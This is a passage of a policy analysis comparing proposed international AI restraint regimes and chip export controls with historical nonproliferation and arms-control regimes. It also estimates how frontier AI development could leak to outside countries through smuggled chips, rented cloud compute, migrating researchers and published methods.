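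Belfield expects members to enforce the agreement partly out of self-interest. A country with strict rules at home wouldn't want to sell chips to a "compute haven" whose companies could undercut its own by ignoring those rules. He acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and research into methods that need less compute. It might also offend large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty draws criticism for dividing countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not.

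Belfield also argues that China would be better off under his agreement than under export controls that cut it off completely, because it could regain access by complying. That argument has weakened since the United States began approving some sales to China without that condition.

As Belfield describes it, the Secure Chips Agreement would still let compliant countries train frontier models, so it is not a restraint regime. It would become one if the agency's rules included a ceiling on training. The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It combines chip controls with restraint more directly. It lets only members buy AI chips and requires them to keep the chips under monitoring.

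The treaty's drafters are more cautious about selling chipmaking equipment, even to members. Chips last only a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer, and a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. If governments could not monitor production and prevent smuggling, the drafters suggest they could halt production of new AI chips. That would sacrifice the benefits of ordinary AI services and would not remove the chips that already exist.

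### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, is the closest existing thing to a chip club. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel founded it in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). ITIF counted 25 signatories in August 2026, while Brookings counted 24 in September.

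The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June along with Germany, the European Union and seven other countries, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*. The group therefore includes four of the five chip producers on Belfield's list. Many of its other members, such as Costa Rica and El Salvador, control no chokepoint in advanced chip production, so the group's size is a poor measure of its power to deny chips.

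Pax Silica's members want a more reliable supply of AI chips, while a restraint club would limit what anyone could do with them. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who launched Pax Silica, told the Kyiv Post that winning the AI race requires "the best innovation and the most diffusion", and defended selling some Nvidia chips to China.

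On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose aims include preventing unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed, although Helberg expected the Dutch to do so soon afterwards. The declaration proposes five working groups but leaves open how governments will carry it out (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

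Some of Pax Silica's tools could still help a restraint club. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify sensitive cargo cryptographically and use AI to flag suspicious shipments, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the money. A similar system could help members find AI chips on their way to a holdout.

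Pax Silica could also be an obstacle. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that warns countries against combining Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate target is a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, one of which, Kazakhstan, also belongs to Pax Silica. But the wording is broad enough to cover a restraint club that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands might try to start without the United States.

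## What happened to earlier regimes that began with few members?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, CoCom and the Missile Technology Control Regime began as small groups of suppliers that agreed to keep dangerous technology from other countries. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, a few great powers limited their own weapons. A small restraint regime for frontier AI would have to do both, because its founders would need to restrain themselves as well as countries with less advanced AI.

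### Seven nuclear suppliers

In May 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion that it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, shows how India had obtained such technology by making suppliers compete. A seller that demanded strict inspections risked losing the contract to one that didn't. When the head of India's atomic programme visited Moscow in 1955, American officials expected the Soviet Union to offer its own deal. British officials feared falling behind the French and the Americans, and Britain gave India the design for its first research reactor.

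An existing committee of exporters had listed goods that should go only to buyers that accepted inspections. But France didn't belong to it, and the list left out the technology for enriching uranium and for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing), the two ways to make the explosive material for a bomb.

The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how the Nuclear Suppliers Group began. Advisers offered Kissinger, then the American secretary of state, a choice between a large public conference and a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear states. He chose the meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London in 1975.

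The group had so few members that each one mattered, and France had the most bargaining power. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and didn't want poorer countries to accuse it of joining a cartel. American officials thought that Japan and West Germany would probably stay out if France did. Kissinger therefore promised the French foreign minister that the group would act only by consensus.

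That promise brought France in, but it also limited the group to rules its least willing member would accept. The United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which would have required a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it had built itself. France opposed this, so the first guidelines required inspections only for listed exports. Members were also supposed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to consult one another about sensitive sales. The guidelines had no legal force, and each government applied them through its own export controls.

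### How much did the group prevent?

Gheorghe traced the supplier of every research reactor, nuclear power plant, and enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world, about 1,700 facilities. She argues that the spread of nuclear weapons slowed because the great powers stopped suppliers from competing to sell the most dangerous technology.

| Period | States that acquired nuclear weapons | Average time between them |
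|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974, before the group | 7 | about 4 years |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | 24 years |

In the mid-1970s, South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France and heavy-water reactors from Canada. American analysts thought it could have a nuclear bomb within ten years. Washington got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. The United States also threatened to stop financing reactors it had already sold to South Korea. By January 1976, South Korea had begun to back down. Because South Korea relied on one seller for each technology, Washington had to win over only two governments.

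The timing fits Gheorghe's argument, but ten nuclear-armed states are too few to prove it. The countries with the strongest reasons to build a bomb may have built one first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had also come into force in 1970, and much of the pressure on South Korea came from Washington alone. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that a country can build simple enrichment centrifuges without much foreign help, which would make export controls less important than whether governments want a bomb. The South Korean case better supports a narrower claim, that a few suppliers can stop a buyer if one of them is powerful and cares enough to pay for the others' cooperation.

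### Thirteen years without regular meetings

The group soon admitted more suppliers, and 15 countries had adopted the guidelines by January 1978. *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1978), the published text, lists Belgium, Czechoslovakia and East Germany among them. But the members stopped meeting that year because they couldn't agree on what to do next, including whether to require full-scope safeguards. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?*, they did not meet regularly again until 1991.

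The guidelines still applied during this period, but members interpreted them differently. In 1978, for example, a French company sold Romania shielded chambers for separating plutonium, at a lower price and with less intrusive inspections than an American competitor offered. Romania used the chambers to extract some plutonium in 1985.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret nuclear weapons programme with foreign help. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted guidelines for dual-use goods, which have both industrial and weapons uses, and its members agreed to require full-scope safeguards for new exports. The group had taken 17 years to close these gaps, and did so only after a near miss. In *Finally a functional regime*, Stewart (2025) argues from newly released archives that the group was incomplete when it began and became a working regime only in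 the 1990s, a delay he traces to France. If he is right, the group's founding explains less of the slowdown between 1975 and 1990 than Gheorghe suggests.

### How consensus works with 48 members

After 1991, the United States expanded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to include other countries that could sell nuclear technology, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and eventually China. Adding them closed off many possible sources of supply, but it also gave every new member a veto over the rules. The group had 48 members in May 2026, according to its slides (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

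If each member independently had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, all members would accept it about 70% of the time in a group of seven and about 9% of the time in a group of 48. Real governments influence one another, so the difference is probably smaller, but a large group that needs consensus usually has more trouble changing its rules than a small one.

The group can still change its rules when a powerful member pushes for it. In September 2008, at the urging of the United States, it exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, even though India's 1974 nuclear test had led to the group's creation. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allows members to sell India nuclear equipment for peaceful use in civil facilities open to inspection. India kept its nuclear weapons, and its military facilities stay closed to inspectors.

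China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 but kept selling reactors to Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and doesn't accept full-scope safeguards. China maintained that an agreement made before it joined covered these sales. Other members objected but couldn't stop them. In Gheorghe's account of how a supplier cartel should work, one member's opposition is enough to block a sale. In practice, the group's consensus requirement let any member block new rules but didn't make a determined member follow existing ones.

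India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Most members support India, but admission requires consensus, as the Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) points out. Gheorghe reports that the United States and Russia favour India's admission, while China would rather admit Pakistan. In June 2026, India was still collecting endorsements from individual members, the latest from Slovakia, according to Newswav's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The group therefore still excludes two countries that could supply others with enrichment or reprocessing technology.

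### The seller outside the group

Pakistan had already shown how much harm a supplier outside the regime could do. *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) describes how the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked at an enrichment plant in the Netherlands and took home centrifuge designs and a list of component makers in 1975, the year the suppliers began meeting in London. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment programme, and Khan later sold the technology abroad.

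Iran paid $3 million for two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment in 1994 and 1995. It had reportedly used this and other parts to assemble 500 working centrifuges by 1995, but the public didn't learn of its enrichment plant at Natanz until August 2002. North Korea received centrifuge designs and components, apparently in exchange for missile technology. Libya spent about $100 million on what was meant to be a complete enrichment plant, and also received a workable bomb design.

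Khan's network got its parts from countries inside and outside the suppliers group. A factory in Malaysia, which was not a member, made centrifuge components, and a company in Dubai shipped them on under false destinations. European engineers and companies in Turkey and South Africa, all from member countries, also took part. In October 2003, the authorities stopped a ship in Italy that was carrying parts for several thousand centrifuges to Libya. They missed the network's Turkish motors and electronics on the same ship, which were found only when it reached Tripoli in March 2004.

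Braun and Chyba warned in 2004 that countries outside the clubs would increasingly trade with one another until export controls no longer mattered. Gheorghe is less pessimistic, arguing that apart from Iran and North Korea, few buyers dared to deal with outside suppliers because doing so would bring pressure from the United States and the group's other members. There were still nine nuclear-armed states when she wrote in 2019, so the worst of the 2004 forecast had not come true, although a single network outside the group had helped one country get a bomb and another come close.

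### CoCom and a false export licence

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an older supplier club that the United States and six West European allies founded in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, which together made most of the world's advanced machine tools and electronics, although neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland also made some. Any member could veto another member's sale of a restricted item.

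The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls was by companies in member countries. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba shipped the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, provided the control systems. The companies obtained export licences by describing the equipment as simpler than it was, so other members had no chance to object. The first contract was worth about $17 million. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 from an employee of a trading company involved in it, and it became public in 1987. Experts still disagree about how much the machines improved Soviet submarines, which were already getting quieter.

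CoCom survived the scandal, but its members closed it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. They had agreed on controls because they had a common opponent. Russia helped found CoCom's much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which no member can veto another's sales.

### Missiles from North Korea

In 1987, the G7 countries (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) formed the Missile Technology Control Regime. They agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload, enough for a fairly simple nuclear warhead, at least 300 kilometres. The regime has no treaty and no inspectors. At least four countries that could build such missiles did not join at first: the Soviet Union, China, Israel and North Korea.

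Export restrictions worked where a project depended on technology from the founding members. Argentina was developing a missile called Condor II with money from Egypt and Iraq and technology from European companies. The project collapsed within a few years, after the founding members restricted exports of that technology and the United States put pressure on Argentina.

The missile regime didn't work against North Korea. North Korea had obtained a few Soviet Scud missiles from Egypt and learned to copy them, and it began shipping the copies to Iran in 1987, the year the regime started. Braun and Chyba report that plans for a larger missile, the Nodong, may have reached Pakistan as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge technology to North Korea the same year. North Korea was outside the missile regime and Pakistan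 was outside the nuclear group, and they supplied each other with technology that members wouldn't sell them.

The Missile Technology Control Regime now has 35 members, including Russia. Some non-members also follow its rules. When Libya abandoned its weapons programmes in 2003, for example, it promised to give up missiles that exceeded the regime's limits.

### Five navies

The Washington Naval Treaty limited its own members' navies. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build battleships, the most expensive weapons of the time. Nine countries came to a conference in Washington in November 1921, but only five, the three rivals plus France and Italy, had to agree on naval limits. Those five signed the treaty in less than three months.

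These five countries owned nearly all the world's modern battleships. Germany had built many before and during the war, but the peace treaty of 1919 already limited its fleet. No other country could overtake the five.

The treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, and gave France and Italy about 1.75 each. It capped the size of ships and their guns, required the navies to scrap many ships, and stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years. Battleships take years to build in large, visible shipyards, so the members could watch one another without inspectors. Finke thinks the treaty is relevant to AI partly because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had built yet.

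The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build, so its members moved some of their competition to cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan had to sign another treaty in 1930 to limit cruiser numbers too. A ceiling on AI training runs could similarly lead companies to put more effort into better training methods.

The Washington treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Finke notes that several members had already broken it, outright or in spirit, before Japan gave notice. Japan did so in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date, after the United States and Britain refused its request for equality. The ratio had seemed tolerable in 1922, but Japan's government now had greater ambitions and a stronger navy, and saw it as an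 insult. A pact that froze the present American lead in AI could give China the same reason to leave as it caught up.

Finke proposes a four-month right of withdrawal, but he would leave it out of an AI agreement if no outsider could reach the frontier. One reason he gives is the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty offers some support for his view, because its members had no right to leave before the end of 1936. By then, however, only naval parity or force could have kept Japan in.

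### Three of the four nuclear powers

When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, only one other country, France, had tested a nuclear weapon. Efforts to ban all tests had failed for years, mainly over inspections. The three governments left underground tests out of the ban because they were the hardest to detect from abroad, and negotiated the rest in less than two weeks. The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

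More than 100 countries joined the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain in signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty within months, but most of them had nothing to test. France refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974, by which time it had learned to test underground and Australia and New Zealand had taken it to the International Court of Justice. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.

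The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty achieved a lot without France and China because its three original members had been causing most of the harm. In 1962 alone, the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than 100 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. France and China together set off between 60 and 70 in the 17 years after the treaty. Radioactive fallout accumulates, so each test avoided made everyone a little safer, whatever France and China did.

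The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, since its founders carried out hundreds more tests underground. It also didn't stop China from getting the bomb. During the negotiations, President Kennedy told his envoy to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help prevent that, or tolerate American action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb 15 months later. MIRI's draft relies on two determined founders to bring other countries under control, but in 1963 the two leading powers could agree only to limit themselves.

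### Who undid them, and how long it took

| Regime | Founders | Capable states left outside | What undid or weakened it | Time after founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 | several smaller exporters | Khan's sales from Pakistan | about 20 years to the shipments to Iran |
| CoCom | 7 | a few neutral countries | a false declaration by companies in member states; later, the loss of a common opponent | more than 30 years; 44 years |
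| Missile Technology Control Regime | 7 | at least 4 | North Korea's exports | less than a year |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 5 | none | Japan's withdrawal | almost 13 years to its notice, 15 to the end |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 3 | France, with China a year away | tests by France and China | immediately, lasting 17 years |

The regimes with few founders were quick to negotiate, and most of them lasted for more than a decade. The table omits attempts that failed before anyone signed, so it makes small agreements look easier to reach than they are. Capable countries that stayed outside did most of the damage to the nuclear and missile supplier clubs and to the test ban. The other two regimes suffered mainly from within. Companies in member states caused CoCom's best-known breach, and Japan ended the Washington treaty, which had no capable outsiders.

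The nuclear and missile supplier groups both kept admitting new members after they began. A small founding group was useful for writing the first rules, but it was no longer enough once more countries learned to make the goods. The suppliers that caused the most trouble were also the hardest to recruit. The United States could persuade Argentina and South Africa to join the nuclear group, but not Pakistan or North Korea, which wanted the weapons and needed the money.

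A leak after 20 years would be a good result for a restraint regime that aimed to delay superintelligence by ten years. But the earlier regimes dealt with technology that spread slowly. American analysts estimated that South Korea would need ten years to build a bomb, whereas in Gan's model a follower catches a halted AI leader in about a year. An AI regime that stopped meeting for 13 years, or took 17 years to cover dual-use goods, would probably fail long before it corrected the mistake.

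### How chips compare

Advanced chips are easier to control than centrifuges or missiles in one important way. Pakistan could build centrifuges from the designs and names of component makers that Khan brought home, and North Korea could learn to make missiles by taking a few apart. But someone who stole the design of an Nvidia chip would still need a factory equipped with ASML's lithography machines to make it.

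Chip controls can also be narrower than CoCom's, which covered a wide range of industrial equipment. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. That share has probably risen since he wrote in 2024, but governments could still leave almost all of the chip trade unrestricted.

The amount of material needed for a bomb has changed much more slowly than the computing power needed for a given AI capability. Braun and Chyba give about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for the crude Hiroshima bomb and 15 or less for an advanced design, a fourfold difference. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a fourfold drop takes about 15 months. Limits on chips therefore need constant revision, unlike limits on uranium, which can remain useful for decades.

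The nuclear group's procedures would be too slow for updating a limit on AI training runs. Its members agree on changes to their lists once a year, the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the combined changes every three years, and each government may wait for that publication before applying them. If the limit on training runs needed to fall threefold each year, it would be 27 times too high after three years without an update.

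Notice periods would also protect members of an AI regime less than they protected the naval powers. A battleship took three to four years to build, so after Japan gave its two years' notice, the others had at least five years before a new Japanese battleship that broke the old limits could enter service. A state leaving an AI regime might be able to start a forbidden training run on its existing chips the day its notice expired, unless the others had disabled those chips first. The notice period is four months in Finke's proposal and twelve in MIRI's draft.

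The commercial pressure to sell is much stronger for chips. Toshiba's subsidiary risked a scandal for $17 million, and Nvidia earns that much in less than an hour. In the 1950s, the United States began selling nuclear technology because it expected others to sell it anyway, with fewer conditions. Some American officials make much the same argument today for continuing to sell chips abroad before Huawei takes the market. India's experience suggests that competition between sellers would weaken the conditions they set. A holdout that could buy from either China or the United States would be in a similarly strong position.

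Gheorghe expects supplier clubs to work best when one great power dominates and to weaken when great powers are bitter rivals. That would make a chip club including both the United States and China hard to run. But she also quotes the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, who points out that Washington and Moscow cooperated in the suppliers group throughout the Cold War despite their other disagreements. They could cooperate partly because both already had nuclear weapons and lost little more than sales by keeping the technology from others. The United States and China might likewise agree to withhold chips from third countries, which would be much easier than agreeing to stop building frontier AI themselves.

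## How would development leak to countries outside?

If the United States and China agreed to stop building frontier AI and to withhold chips from everyone else, some of the prohibited work could still move to countries outside the regime. Climate economists call the equivalent problem carbon leakage. When a country makes its factories pay for their emissions, some production moves to countries that don't, and the extra emissions there cancel part of the reduction at home.

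The leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimates it for manufacturing in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate is about 3% and the average 14%, with much higher rates in small open economies and in industries such as basic metals. Forecasts tend to be higher. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies of schemes in which companies trade a limited number of permits to pollute, and the average predicted rate was 27%.

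Broader membership reduces carbon leakage. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowers the predicted leakage rate by about 4.7 percentage points. A single large member can reduce leakage much more. In one model they cite, leakage through trade competition falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort.

AI development could leave a country faster than steelmaking can. A steel company has to build a mill abroad, but an AI developer can rent a data centre there and send its software over the internet. The developer would also have more reason to leave, because a carbon price only makes production more expensive, while a restraint regime could forbid frontier training altogether. But few countries have enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, whereas many already have steel mills.

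The same leakage rate could also do more harm in AI than in climate policy. If 3% of a cut in emissions leaks, the other 97% still slows global warming, but a single holdout that obtains 3% of the world's AI chips may be able to train a frontier model.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers had taken about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median amount would be enough for two simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^27 FLOP each.

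Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell.

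| Basis of the estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legal supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Sales by dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two medians are fairly close, but each depends on guesses. Epoch AI based its estimate of the detection rate partly on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

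Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 chips reached China.

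Customs records also suggest smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may already be included in the allegations.

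### Would smuggling fall if China were a party?

Epoch AI's figure measures how far buyers in China evaded another country's export controls. Selling the banned chips is legal in China, so dealers can look for customers fairly openly. If China joined a restraint regime, it would have to ban that trade and let inspectors look for the chips, which would shrink the largest source of demand. The 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China during 2025 would cost more than $8 billion at the Supermicro prices, and few of the remaining holdouts could spend that much on smuggled chips.

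Some new demand for smuggled chips would appear, however, because many countries can now buy Nvidia's chips legally and those that stayed outside the regime would have to smuggle them. Chips might also become cheaper. Carbon limits can reduce demand for coal and oil, which lowers their price and encourages other countries to burn more. Similarly, a halt to frontier training would leave companies in member states with expensive chips they no longer needed. China, now the main destination for smuggled chips, could become a source of them.

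Smuggling would probably still be much lower if China were in the regime, but even a small amount could matter. A holdout with 33,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of Epoch AI's median estimate, would need about two and a half years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after about two years it could get an equally capable model from a 100-day run.

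China's membership also wouldn't rule out a secret buyer inside the Chinese or American government. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of chips, which would have been about 330,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than the low end of the smuggling estimate.

### Following each chip

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would track every new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties would need authorisation to sell even ordinary advanced chips, such as phone processors, to outsiders. A small regime could do all this without help from the buyers' governments, as long as the chipmaking states had joined or agreed to comply.

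For chips that companies have already installed, the draft relies on its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The limit applies to memory as well as computing power, and chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast links connect them or if they work on the same task. Governments would have 120 days to find clusters above the limit and move them into declared facilities, then update their registers at least every 90 days. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrap and then sell it.

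Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Those chips would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which monitoring begins under the draft. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

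The registers would show a member state that chips had disappeared, but not where they had gone. A holdout would have no duty to declare its clusters, so the parties would need help from the countries that chips pass through. Malaysia already provides some help. In July 2025 it announced that it would require permits to export American-made AI chips or move them through its territory, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025).

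Malaysian customs officers later stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). At the Supermicro prices, this shipment is only about a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It concludes that stopping this trade will take sustained cooperation with governments in the region and checks on buyers after the sale.

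### Rented computing

A developer can use chips abroad without importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025).

Epoch AI's smuggling figure leaves out such arrangements, which American rules generally allowed when it made the estimate. They may provide Chinese companies with more compute than smuggling does. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents through cloud services. Even the low end is slightly above the median estimate for smuggled chips. The range is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure and apparently don't share it with the American government.

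Washington has begun to restrict this access. In August 2026, an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 12 November, Chinese companies were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared tighter rules, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026). Four days later, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US had introduced the restrictions. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes them as an interim final rule to keep companies from using the cloud to get around limits on physical exports.

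Negotiations over a restraint regime would give outsiders much more time to sign rental contracts. But the provider keeps possession of rented chips, so a government that controls the provider can cut off access later. American cloud companies have about 80% of the world's advanced AI computing power, so the United States could block most of this access by itself.

MIRI's draft would at first let outsiders keep renting chips in member states, because inspectors would already be checking those chips for prohibited training. If that proved too risky, the parties could ban it. They would need the host country's help mainly where a local company owned the data centre.

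Closing one route to AI chips may push companies toward another. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China. By July, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. A ban on renting would give companies a similar reason to buy smuggled chips.

### Laboratories and researchers that move

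A company could also move its whole laboratory to a holdout. Its home government could stop it from exporting its chips and seize any assets it left behind, but only the host government could close the new laboratory.

To limit such moves, MIRI's draft forbids parties to help prohibited research anywhere, which rules out funding, hosting or teaching it as well as supplying chips. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each party would have to stop the part of the work under its own jurisdiction. If even one of the three countries belonged to the regime, the company would lose its money, its operator or its chips, and would have to find a replacement elsewhere.

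To reach people abroad, a party needs laws that apply to its citizens and companies wherever they are. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Such a law works best on people who want to return home and companies that want to keep doing business there, and less well on somebody who settles in a holdout for good.

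The parties could start by watching fairly few people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and say many people believe frontier development depends on a few hundred of them. But if they are right, a holdout might need to recruit only a few hundred people. It would also have many less experienced candidates, since about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

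Paying researchers to stay may work better than threatening them. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries seeking weapons. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each per year would cost a restraint regime $5 billion annually, less than the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run in 2028.

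The parties could offer that money, interview researchers and keep track of where they worked without any outside country's consent. Once a researcher had emigrated, the parties would need the new country to refuse a work permit or report what the researcher was doing. Chip controls would still limit what the emigrants could achieve, because a few hundred experts can't train a frontier model without a large cluster.

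### Published methods and Plan A

The research ban in MIRI's draft also covers publication, since a single discovery can help outsiders a great deal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A party can stop publication at home on its own, but it can't stop research in a holdout country without that country's cooperation.

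Plan A would publish nearly all AI research, and it accepts that this would help outsiders. It argues that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and that independent experts can check a company's safety claims only if they can see its work. Companies would also have less reason to race for new methods if competitors could copy them immediately.

Plan A roughly estimates how much progress in methods would leak under different levels of secrecy. Suppose that a holdout has 29,000 H100s, none of which fail, and that methods inside the regime improve threefold a year. The holdout does no research of its own and learns only what leaks. Leaked progress is measured in doublings of efficiency. The last column shows how long it would be before the holdout could match today's run of 10^27 FLOP within 100 days of training.

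| Policy | Progress that leaks | Time until the holdout can match the run |
|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% | 3.1 years |
| Keep research in secure sites and publish edited reports | 47% | 4.5 years |
| Also stop researchers from leaving the sites | 14% | 15 years |

In this example, full publication shortens the delay by almost 12 years compared with the strictest policy. But the authors doubt that anyone could keep methods secret from determined governments, so the strictest policy might leak far more than 14%. Their main defence is to slow the discovery of new methods. They would also steer companies towards larger training runs and towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks.

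Rodriguez and Cox also report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is probably true while the open projects are advancing, but Plan A would pause them in 2035, and a slower project could then catch up. According to a passage quoted in *AI 2040* itself, the published progress that sets off the 2031 dispute over AI that keeps learning would be a "huge gift" to any covert projects.

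### Released and copied models

An outsider gains more from a finished model than from a published method, because somebody else has already paid for the training. Plan A would therefore publish research but keep model weights secret. It would limit the data leaving each research centre to about one megabyte a second and make all of that data public. At that speed, copying a two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters would take 23 days, even if the transfer used the whole connection.

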